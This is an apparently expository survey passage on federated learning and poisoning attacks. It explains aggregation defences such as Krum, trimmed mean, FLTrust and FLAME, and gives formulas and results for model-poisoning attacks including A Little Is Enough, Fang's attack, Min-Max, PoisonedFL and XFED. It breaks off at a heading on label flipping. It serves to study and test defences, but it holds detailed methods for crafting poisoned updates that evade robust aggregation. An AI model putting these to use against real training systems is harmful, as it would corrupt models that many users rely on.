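# Testing the Robustness of Federated Learning with Poisoning Attacks

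## Federated learning, poisoning and the question a robustness test asks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without collecting that data. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client downloads the current model from a central server, trains it on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, since photographs and typed messages are useful training data that people have good reason not to upload. Its uses have since spread, and *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists next-word prediction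 in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank.

Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check them. A client under an attacker's control can train on falsified data, or skip the training and send a made-up update, and the result becomes part of the model that every client receives. Researchers call this poisoning and describe such a client as compromised. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the system's ability to stay unaffected by threats, or to recover from them automatically, while still performing reliably. One way to measure robustness is to poison a training run on purpose and see how much worse the model becomes.

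### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server selects some clients and sends them the current model, each client computes an update, and the server combines the updates and changes the model.

Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $L_k(w)$ for the average loss (the size of the model's errors) on client $k$'s data, and $p_k$ for that client's share of all the training examples. The aim is to make the overall loss $L(w) = \sum_k p_k L_k(w)$ as small as possible. McMahan and colleagues described two ways of doing so. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient per round, $\nabla L_k(w_t)$, which is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server takes a step the opposite way:

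$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k p_k \nabla L_k(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In FedAvg, the client repeats the step $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla L_k(w^k)$ many times on small batches of its data before it reports to the server, which then averages the local models, again with the weights $p_k$. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 local steps in one round. If the client makes one pass with all its data in one batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. With the extra local work, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with FedSGD, and fewer rounds also give an attacker fewer chances to interfere.

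Work on poisoning mostly uses a notation that covers both methods. Client $k$ sends its update $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$, and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s \, A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n)$$

where $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $\eta_s$ is the server's own learning rate and $A$ is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns $n$ updates into one. If $A$ is the plain mean and $\eta_s = 1$, this gives the same model as averaging the clients' models with equal weights. The names in the literature are loose on this point. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared the text and code of earlier work and found that several data-poisoning studies which report FedAvg in fact run this variant, known as FedOpt, with a server rate of 1.

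### Phones and organisations

An attacker's opportunities depend on who the clients are. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical application has one million to ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Most devices never take part, and those that do probably take part only once. For example, with ten million phones and 1,000 rounds of 1,000 phones each, a given phone takes part 0.1 times on average.

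Cross-silo training joins a small number of organisations, from two to about a hundred, and normally all of them take part in every round. A single compromised hospital among twenty therefore supplies a twentieth of the updates throughout training and can adjust its attack to how the model responds, whereas a single compromised phone can do almost nothing. A defence that tracks each client's behaviour over time also makes sense only if the same clients return in later rounds.

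### How the data differ between clients

Assigning the training examples to clients at random would give every client a small sample of the same population. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Each client's loss $L_k$ would then equal the overall loss $L$ on average, and honest clients would send similar updates.

Real clients' data are non-IID, which makes honest clients' updates differ from one another. Avent and colleagues sort the differences in the data into several kinds. People write the same letter with different slants. Kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos, but hardly anywhere else. A parked car looks different under snow. Two users may want different next words after the same sentence, and some users produce far more data than others.

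The standard research datasets are not divided among clients, so experimenters have to simulate the unevenness. CIFAR-10, for example, is a single set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Experimenters usually split it with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. For each client, they draw a list of ten proportions, one per class, and fill the client's dataset to match. When the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is large, every client gets nearly the same mixture, and when it is close to zero, one or two classes dominate each client. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

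In 2020, Minghong Fang and colleagues used an alternative to the Dirichlet split that sorts clients into as many groups as there are classes and gives each group a disproportionately large share of one class. Khan and colleagues compared the two methods. Fang's split gives all clients about the same amount of data, usually with some of every class, and the data are IID across the clients within a group. The Dirichlet split gives clients different amounts of data with whole classes missing, which more closely resembles datasets collected from real users.

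The choice of split can change a test's result. Khan and colleagues trained a clothing classifier on the Fashion-MNIST images with a fifth of the clients compromised and trimmed mean (defined below) as the aggregation rule. At the most uneven setting of each split, accuracy without an attack was 84% with Fang's split and 86% with the Dirichlet split. The same model-poisoning attack reduced it to 75% and 59%, respectively. They attribute the gap to the spread of the honest updates, because a malicious update doesn't stand out when the honest ones lie far apart. The two splits measure unevenness on different scales, so the comparison cannot show whether the gap comes from the kind of split or the degree of unevenness. Still, it shows that experiments described as "non-IID" can differ considerably in difficulty.

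### Attacks and threat models

A data-poisoning attack changes only the training data on a compromised client. The client's software then trains as normal on false examples, such as cat photographs labelled "dog". A model-poisoning attack changes the update itself before the client sends it. Since poisoned data also produce an altered update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, and a defence that stopped every possible malicious update would stop both. They leave open how far data poisoning can match the effects of model poisoning. Data poisoning is the weaker attack, but feeding false data to a device may be much easier than rewriting its software, so an attacker may be able to poison data on many more clients.

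Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack aims to make the model give a chosen wrong answer on inputs with a certain feature and behave normally on all others. The feature can be an artificial mark that the attacker adds to an image, or something that occurs naturally. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the model labels every green car a bird. The two categories can overlap, because a backdoor whose feature appears in every test input amounts to an untargeted attack.

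Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks or backdoors matter more. Khan and colleagues consider backdoors much weaker because they affect only some inputs. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) also concentrate on untargeted attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board*, on the grounds that these can hurt many users and go unnoticed for a long time. Avent and colleagues, however, point out that a backdoor may need fewer compromised clients and that defences against untargeted attacks often miss it. Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge an attack by how many wrong answers it causes or by how little an attacker needs to cause them.

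A result about robustness means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and controls. The attacker's goal is one of the aims above. In federated learning, the model is hard to keep secret because the server sends it to every participant. However, an attacker whose clients participate only occasionally sees outdated copies. The attacker may also know the aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. Control covers how many clients are compromised, how often they participate, whether they can coordinate, and whether they can alter only their data or also their updates.

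Khan and colleagues describe a typical strong attacker, which wants to lower accuracy on all inputs, knows the aggregation rule and every honest update, and controls 20% of the clients. In some of their experiments, it does not see the honest updates. Theorists usually assume an even stronger attacker, which they call "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send anything. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the compromised clients know the rule, see all the other updates and work together. A defence that holds against such attackers also holds against weaker ones, but an attack that depends on these powers is less informative, because a real attacker may never have them. Researchers also dispute what share of clients anyone could plausibly compromise. The server and outsiders can also attack a federated system,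 but research on poisoning generally assumes the server is honest.

### Aggregation rules

The plain mean offers no protection. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can set the mean to any value $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of all the other updates. Other rules try to limit the influence of any one update. Below, $f$ is the number of compromised clients the server prepares for.

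With norm bounding, the server still averages the updates but first limits the length of each one. If $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the server multiplies the update by $\tau / \lVert \Delta_k \rVert$, which shortens it to length $\tau$ without changing its direction.

Krum chooses one update and discards the rest. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ other updates nearest to it, then picks the update with the lowest score. If Krum instead summed the distances to all the other updates, two attackers could defeat it together. One would send an extreme value to drag the centre of all the updates away, and the other would place its own update exactly at the new centre and be chosen.

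Krum keeps only one client's update, which can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and non-IID data, the plain mean reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, reached 86.2%. Zhang and colleagues implement Multi-Krum by selecting all $m$ updates at once, while Shejwalkar and colleagues pick one update, remove it, recompute the scores and repeat.

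Two further rules treat each model parameter, or coordinate, separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both for training with dishonest participants in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ values in each coordinate, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fixed number at each end and averages the rest. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) formally defines it as dropping a fraction $\beta$ at each end. Experimenters often drop as many values as there are compromised clients, which assumes that the server knows that number. Both rules take little computation. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the trimmed mean matched the plain mean's 86.6% and the median reached 84.2%.

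Three more elaborate defences recur in the literature. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to that of its own update. DnC ("divide and conquer") takes a random sample of coordinates, finds the direction along which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction to discard outliers, shortens any others that exceed a common limit and adds random noise to remove any backdoor that is left.

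### The deviation that remains

The deviation measures how well an aggregation rule copes with an attack in a single round. It is the distance between the combined update with compromised clients present and the one that honest clients alone would have produced. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter and eight honest clients send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Their mean is 1.0.

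Two attackers join and send −100 each. The plain mean of the ten values is then −19.2, which moves the model in the wrong direction. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end discards both attackers' values, along with the honest 1.1 and 1.2 at the top, and averages the other six to 0.95. If the attackers instead send 0.8, a value that one honest client also sent, the trimmed mean is still 0.95. Trimming prevents the large error but leaves the result 0.05 below the honest mean. The attackers can cause that deviation with an inconspicuous value as easily as with an extreme one, but no pair of values can push the result lower.

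The same ten clients give different results under the other rules. In the table below, norm bounding uses a limit of 1.2, Krum and Multi-Krum are configured for two compromised clients, and Multi-Krum averages eight updates.

| Aggregation rule | Attackers send −100 | Attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −19.2 | 0.96 |
| Norm bounding | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 0.91 |
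| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Against Krum and Multi-Krum, the crude attack (−100) fails completely, while the quiet one (0.8) succeeds a little, because two extra values at 0.8 make the lower end of the honest range look like its centre. Against norm bounding, the crude attack works better, because attackers can still push backwards with the full permitted length. A tester would therefore rank Krum above the trimmed mean after trying only −100, but below it after trying only 0.8.

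A deviation of 0.05 hardly matters when the honest clients agree on 1.0, since the model still covers 95% of the intended step. But the deviation grows as the clients disagree more. If the honest updates are spread ten times as widely around the same mean, from −1 to 3, and the attackers copy the lowest, the trimmed mean is 0.5. At twenty times the original spread it is zero, and training in that coordinate stops. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a rule by its squared deviation divided by the variance of the honest updates, and proves that no rule can reduce the worst case of this ratio to zero.

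Attackers can push the model in the same direction every round, so small deviations add up. Honest clients compute each update from the current model, so they pull it back if it has drifted away from what suits their data. This pull weakens as training approaches the lowest overall loss, where the honest updates average to zero. With non-IID data, the individual updates do not shrink to zero there, because each client still pulls towards its own examples. The spread that hides an attacker's update therefore remains. A steady deviation can then hold the model short of the lowest loss, at the point where the honest pull balances the attack.

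It is hard to tell from the one-parameter case whether a model that stops there is noticeably worse. Even the small digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1.66 million parameters, and an attacker can choose which way to push each one. Someone planting a backdoor does not need to lower general accuracy, as long as the deviation keeps pushing the model towards the chosen wrong answer. All work on poisoning therefore concerns whether an attacker can steer the remaining deviation, round after round, into real harm. An empirical robustness test is a search for an attack that does this. Finding one shows that the defence fails under that threat model, but a better attack may still exist if the search fails.

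## How model-poisoning attacks are built

A compromised client can send any update, so the attacker has to choose its direction and length. Aggregation rules discard or shorten updates that lie far from the rest, while an update close to the honest ones may do no damage. Published attacks differ mainly in how they balance damage against closeness to the honest updates, and in how much the attacker must know.

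Most of the attacks in current use are several years old. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark includes eight untargeted ones: Gaussian noise, sign flipping, A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, mimic, Fang's attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum. Gaussian noise dates from 2017, and Min-Max and Min-Sum from 2021. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) still compares its new attack with four of the eight.

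In the formulas below, exactly $f$ of a round's $n$ clients are compromised. The honest updates have mean $\bar\Delta$, and $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation in coordinate $j$. A compromised client sends $\Delta'$.

### Noise and reversed updates

The Gaussian attack requires no knowledge beyond the size of the model. Each compromised client draws its update at random,

$$\Delta' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I),$$

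so every coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to the 2017 paper that introduced Krum. It probes whether a rule has any protection against outliers. If two of ten clients send such noise, the plain mean picks up noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s/10 \approx 0.14s$ in each coordinate, and a large enough $s$ drowns out the honest clients.

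Krum and the median filter out large random noise, and noise small enough to get past them mostly cancels out. After 100 rounds, independent errors add up to only about ten times the size of one error, whereas errors of the same size that all point in the same direction add up to 100 times.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, included a Gaussian attack to show that random updates do not work. They matched the noise to the real updates in each coordinate, compromised 20 of 100 clients and tried five classifiers with Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the error rate changed by three percentage points or less. The exception was a classifier of tissue images trained with the trimmed mean, whose error rate rose from 17% to 25%.

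Sign flipping requires only what the client already has. The client trains honestly, then reverses the result:

$$\Delta'_k = -\lambda \Delta_k, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Because honest updates tend to point the same way, so do the reversed ones, and their effects add up. But a reversed update is easy to spot when the honest clients agree. In the previous section's example, where eight honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2, two sign-flipping clients with $\lambda = 1$ would send about −1. Krum would exclude them, and the trimmed mean would again be 0.95. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust rules such as Krum and the median can defend against both attacks.

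### A Little Is Enough

Early defences assumed that an attacker has to make large changes to do harm. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to many parameters can suffice. All compromised clients send the same update, shifted from the honest mean by a fixed number of standard deviations in every coordinate:

$$\Delta'_j = \bar\Delta_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

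The sign can also be negative, as it is in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). The attacker does not need to see the honest clients' updates or know the aggregation rule. The compromised clients first train honestly and pool their results to estimate the mean and the standard deviations. This assumes that all clients' updates follow roughly the same normal distribution, which is less plausible with non-IID data.

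The attacker sets $z$ by working out how many honest clients it needs on its side to control the median. With 50 clients, a majority is 26. An attacker with 12 compromised clients therefore needs 14 of the 38 honest ones to lie even further out than its own value, which leaves 24 on the near side. The largest suitable $z$ is the point below which a standard normal distribution has 24/38, or 63%, of its mass. That gives $z \approx 0.34$. In general, with $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ honest clients needed and $\phi$ the cumulative normal distribution,

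$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \phi(z) < \frac{n - f - s}{n - f} \right\}.$$

The formula differs between sources. The February 2019 preprint has $(n-s)/n$ on the right, which mistakenly counts the compromised clients among those whose values vary. In this example, it gives 36/50 and a $z$ of about 0.58. A review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, quotes the corrected fraction. Zhang and colleagues also have the correct fraction, but they misprint the permitted range, $\mu - z\sigma$ to $\mu + z\sigma$, with a minus sign at both ends.

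The attack works particularly well against Krum. If the coordinates vary independently, the average squared distance between two honest updates is $2\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. Between a malicious update and an honest one, it is only $(1 + z^2)\sum_j \sigma_j^2$, or $1.12\sum_j \sigma_j^2$ for $z = 0.34$, and between malicious copies it is zero. Krum selects an update whose nearest neighbours are close, so it will tend to choose a malicious one.

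Baruch and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about a fifth of them compromised, and set $z = 1$. The model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum and 45% under a trimmed mean. It lost 52% under Bulyan, a rule that shortlists updates with Krum and then takes a trimmed mean of the shortlist. The plain mean did best, with a loss of 28%, because it averages the malicious shift over all clients. For example, if 24% of clients shift their updates by $1.5\sigma$, the mean shifts by only $0.36\sigma$.

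However, the corrected formula gives a maximum $z$ of only about 0.28 for ten compromised clients out of 51. The published damage therefore comes from a shift more than three times as large as the formula allows. Two tests that both report using "A Little Is Enough" may differ that much in strength, and readers can't tell unless $z$ is reported.

### Inner-product manipulation

The guarantees for rules such as Krum and the median limit how far the combined update can lie from the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that this is not enough. For training to make progress, the combined update must point broadly the same way as the true one, which means that their inner product must not be negative. When the true update is short, even a small deviation can reverse the direction. The attack sends the honest mean backwards:

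$$\Delta' = -\varepsilon \bar\Delta = -\frac{\varepsilon}{n-f} \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \Delta_i$$

Zhang and colleagues print the sum without dividing it by $n - f$. With eight honest clients, that would make the malicious update eight times as long as it should be.

Against the plain mean, the effect is easy to work out. Suppose two of ten clients are compromised. The combined update is

$$\frac{8\bar\Delta - 2\varepsilon\bar\Delta}{10} = (0.8 - 0.2\varepsilon)\,\bar\Delta,$$

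which points backwards only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 4. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the model still moves in the right direction, at 60% of its normal speed. In general the threshold is $(n-f)/f$, which is above 1 whenever the attackers are in the minority. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, a value that can only slow the plain mean down, never reverse it.

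Krum is vulnerable to such small values. In an example from Xie and colleagues, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the attackers' values are identical and close to the lowest honest ones. If the attackers had sent −10, Krum would have selected 0.14.

The median fails because attackers who place all their values on one side push it towards the edge of the honest range, which often has the wrong sign near the end of training. Xie and colleagues proved that when honest clients outnumber compromised ones by one, attackers can reverse the median on average if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. Here $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number compromised, and $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any coordinate.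 With 12 of 25 clients compromised, the limit is $0.29\sigma$. The true gradient eventually falls below this limit because it shrinks towards zero during training and $\sigma$ does not.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. With 12 of 25 clients compromised, the median failed for positive $\varepsilon$ and stalled even at $\varepsilon = 0$. With 11 compromised, Krum failed at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at smaller positive values but withstood $\varepsilon = 10$. Blanchard and colleagues had included a reversed gradient in their original tests of Krum, but they had made it very large, and Krum discarded it. However, the attack needs a good estimate of the honest mean, and these experiments gave the attacker almost half the clients.

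### Mimic

In the mimic attack, every compromised client copies the update of one honest client, $i^*$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta_{i^*}$$

When malicious clients copy an honest client's update, no filter can separate the copies from the original by their values. The attack tests how an aggregation rule treats honest clients with unusual data. If two of ten clients copy a third, the plain mean gives the third client's data a weight of 30%, up from the 12.5% it would have among the eight honest clients alone. A rule that discards updates far from the majority may do worse, because the copies can make one unusual client look typical and other honest clients look like outliers.

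In the eight-client example, the attackers who sent 0.8 were mimicking the lowest honest client. This tactic did more damage when the honest values were further apart. With IID data, mimicry does little damage because the copied client's update differs from the others only by chance, and the differences average out over many rounds.

### Searching for a damaging update

The attacks so far follow fixed formulas. An attacker who can simulate the aggregation rule can instead search for the update that moves the result furthest. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, a conference paper of 2021, wrote this as an optimisation problem. With the $f$ compromised clients all sending the same update, the attacker solves

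$$\max_{\Delta'} \ \bigl\lVert \bar\Delta - A(\underbrace{\Delta', \dots, \Delta'}_{f}, \Delta_{f+1}, \dots, \Delta_n) \bigr\rVert \quad \text{subject to } A \text{ accepting } \Delta'.$$

The acceptance condition depends on the rule $A$. Krum has to select the malicious update, and Multi-Krum has to include all $f$ copies of it in its average. The median and the trimmed mean do not accept or reject whole updates, so the attacker maximises the distance without this condition.

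Searching over millions of parameters is impractical. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix a direction $p$ and search only for the step length $\gamma$:

$$\Delta' = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$$

The attacker can shift a malicious update in one of three directions: the reverse of the honest updates' mean, scaled to length 1; the negative sign of that mean in each coordinate; or the negative standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate. The attacker starts with a large scaling factor $\gamma$ for the chosen direction, then reduces it if the aggregation rule rejects the update and increases it if the rule accepts, making smaller adjustments each time. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates uses clean updates from the compromised clients instead.

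#### Fang's attack

Fang and colleagues had already used a search of this kind in 2019, in the same work that introduced the grouped data split. Later papers also call their attack Stat-Opt. Its goal takes direction into account. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if parameter $j$ would increase in an honest round and $-1$ if it would decrease. The attacker maximises $s^\top(w - w')$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the models after the round without and with the attack. Against Krum, the compromised clients send

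$$\Delta' = -\lambda s,$$

and the attacker starts from an upper bound on $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum chooses the malicious update. Shejwalkar and colleagues print this formula with two minus signs that cancel, which would make the attack help the training.

An attacker doesn't need to search for the best values to send against the trimmed mean or the median. If a parameter would increase without the attack, any values below the lowest honest one are optimal, and if it would decrease, any values above the highest honest one are optimal. As in the eight-client example, the damage comes from the honest values that the trimmed mean drops at the opposite end. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates draws its values from a range three to four estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean.

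Fang and colleagues tested their attack on a neural network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits by 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. The table gives error rates. "Partial" means that the attacker saw only the compromised clients' data and models, and "full" means that it saw every client's. The attacker knew the aggregation rule in both cases.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Gaussian noise | Fang, partial | Fang, full |
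|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

The Krum version of the attack has a weakness because it measures its step from the current model. The malicious update therefore always points backwards, and Krum will select it only if some honest updates lie nearby. In the eight-client example, Krum never selects it, because even at $\lambda = 0$ a malicious update has a Krum score of 4.26, against 0.08 for an honest client at the centre. The attack probably worked so well on MNIST because each client took a single step on 32 images, which makes honest updates noisy. The search for $\lambda$ by repeated halving can also overshoot, leaving $\lambda$ at little more than half the largest value at which Krum would select the update. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's comparison on CIFAR-10, Fang's attack reduced accuracy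 under Krum by 22 percentage points, and their own tailored search reduced it by 44.

#### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed two attacks for an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule. Both replace the real rule with a general test of whether an update looks normal. Later work groups them with the tailored searches under the name Dyn-Opt. Min-Max looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

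$$\max_i \lVert \Delta' - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

In the eight-client example, the two extremes are 0.8 and 1.2, so the limit is 0.4. An attacker pushing downwards from the mean of 1.0 must stay within 0.4 of the highest value, 1.2, so it sends 0.8, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.2$. Krum selects 0.9 instead, so passing the general test does not guarantee that a particular rule will accept the update.

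Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta' - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Because the sum of squared distances grows with distance from the mean, this limit keeps the attacker no further from the mean than the most distant honest client. The answer in the example is again 0.8. Zhang and colleagues give a looser limit, the sum of the distances between all pairs of honest clients, which would let an attacker send about 0.53.

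In tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, a model trained with the trimmed mean reached 67.7% accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the clients compromised, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 41.6 points, Min-Sum by 33.5 and A Little Is Enough by 22.8. A search-based attack tailored to the trimmed mean reduced it by 45.8 points, only slightly more than Min-Max. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, Min-Max still reduced accuracy by 38.7 points.

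#### Projected gradient ascent

All of these searches derive their direction from the honest updates. Projected gradient ascent, which Shejwalkar and colleagues introduced in 2021, derives it from the model's errors. The attacker starts from the current model $w_t$ and trains it in reverse on clean data from the compromised clients, repeating the step

$$w' \leftarrow w' + \eta \nabla L(w')$$

so that the loss rises. The difference $u = w' - w_t$ is the raw malicious update. The attacker shortens it if necessary to the average length $\tau$ of the clean updates it can see, then searches for the multiplier $\gamma$ that moves the combined update furthest from the honest mean:

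$$\Delta' = \gamma \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\right) u$$

Against norm bounding, the attacker does not need to search because it can scale the update to the maximum permitted length. Against the plain mean, it can multiply the update by up to $10^{20}$. The attack requires the current model, some clean data and knowledge of the aggregation rule. Its advantage is that the update points in a direction known to make the model worse, at least on the attacker's data.

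### Why the largest accepted step may not do the most harm

The optimisation problem measures how far an attack moves the combined update in one round, but the attacker wants a bad model at the end of training. An attack can move the update without making the model worse. If the attackers in the eight-client example send 100 instead of −100, the trimmed mean rises to 1.05. The deviation is still 0.05, but the model merely takes a slightly longer step in the right direction. Fang and colleagues compared versions of their attack with and without the directional term $s$. Both versions worked against Krum, but the directional one did much better against the trimmed mean and the median.

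Some poisoned updates that a defence accepts improve the model. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks on Krum with MNIST, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the malicious update followed the reverse of the honest clients' mean update, but fell by 24.1 points when it followed the negative sign of that mean. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, A Little Is Enough raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the regularising effect of a little noise. Another likely reason is that Krum normally uses a single client's update, whereas the attack supplies something close to the average of many.

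A long step can also lead other aggregation rules to reject the malicious updates. If Multi-Krum averages $m$ updates and $k$ of them are malicious, each at distance $\gamma$ from the honest mean, the average moves by roughly $k\gamma/m$. Two accepted copies at a distance of 0.2 therefore move the average more than one at 0.3. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Min-Max usually takes longer steps than Min-Sum. On MNIST, Krum rejected most of the Min-Max updates, and the attack reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 28.5 for Min-Sum. Under Multi-Krum, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 16.3 points and Min-Sum by 13.2, because each accepted Min-Max copy moved the average further.

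Finally, the most damaging update in one round may work against the attacker's updates in other rounds. An attacker who recalculates the direction each time may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next.

### Attacks across rounds and without coordination

*PoisonedFL* (2024, presented at CVPR 2025) addresses this last problem. Earlier attacks coordinate the compromised clients within a round but not across rounds. PoisonedFL keeps pushing the model in the same direction throughout training, without needing the honest clients' updates. The attacker registers fake clients instead of breaking into real devices, which is cheaper but fails if the server can verify who its clients are.

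Unlike nearly all the attacks above, XFED does not require compromised clients to share data or send matching updates. Mouri and colleagues argue that such coordination is hard to sustain, because in a system with a million participants, an attacker with a fifth of them would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact without anyone noticing. In XFED, malware on each device works alone. It trains honestly, then shifts the result in an opposing direction. The size of the shift is based on how much the global model has typically moved between rounds, assuming that honest clients come to differ from one another by about as much. The malware uses no information about the aggregation rule or any other client.

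The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy by in Mouri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The last column gives the result for the most damaging of four attacks (Fang's attack, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum). In all four, the attacker had access to all the compromised clients' updates, and in Fang's attack the attacker also knew the aggregation rule. Mouri and colleagues did not run Fang's attack against FLAME or FLTrust.

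| Defence | Accuracy without attack | PoisonedFL | XFED | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 86.5% | 62.4 | 76.5 | 72.2 (Fang) |
| Median | 82.4% | 38.2 | 26.1 | 34.6 (Fang) |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 50.9 | 51.2 | 52.4 (Fang) |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 3.5 | 21.9 | 22.4 (A Little Is Enough) |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 8.9 | 67.5 | 62.2 (A Little Is Enough) |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 6.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 (A Little Is Enough) |

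PoisonedFL did the most damage to the median but almost none to Multi-Krum, so a consistent direction doesn't help much if the rule filters out the updates. On CIFAR-10, at least one older attack did more damage than XFED to each of the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, although Mouri and colleagues describe XFED as stronger than existing attacks by wide margins in almost all cases. More notably, XFED came close to those older attacks with far less information. On MNIST, FLAME also lost 79 points under XFED, compared with 34 under Min-Max.

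FLTrust limited XFED to 8.8 points by using the server's own clean data. Mouri and colleagues object that a server holding such data departs from the purpose of federated learning, although the data need not come from clients. XFED is also limited in practice because each compromised client needs a history of global models to set its step length. Organisations that take part in every round would have this history, but a phone that trains only once would not, because it sees a single model.

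## How data-poisoning and backdoor attacks are built

The attacks in the previous section all require control over what a client sends. An attacker who can change only a client's training data has to leave the update to the client's own software. Write $\text{Train}(w_t, D)$ for the model that this software produces from the current model $w_t$ and a dataset $D$. The attacker chooses a poisoned dataset $D_p$, and the client sends

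$$\Delta' = \text{Train}(w_t, D_p) - w_t.$$

The attacker can therefore produce only updates that honest training on some dataset would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 5, but an attacker who edits the update can set it to any number. A data-poisoning attacker also has no access to the device's software, so it cannot read the current model and adapt the data to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore assume that it poisons the data once, before training starts.

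In return, the attacker needs less access to each device, and Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that it could compromise about ten times as many clients this way.

### Label flipping

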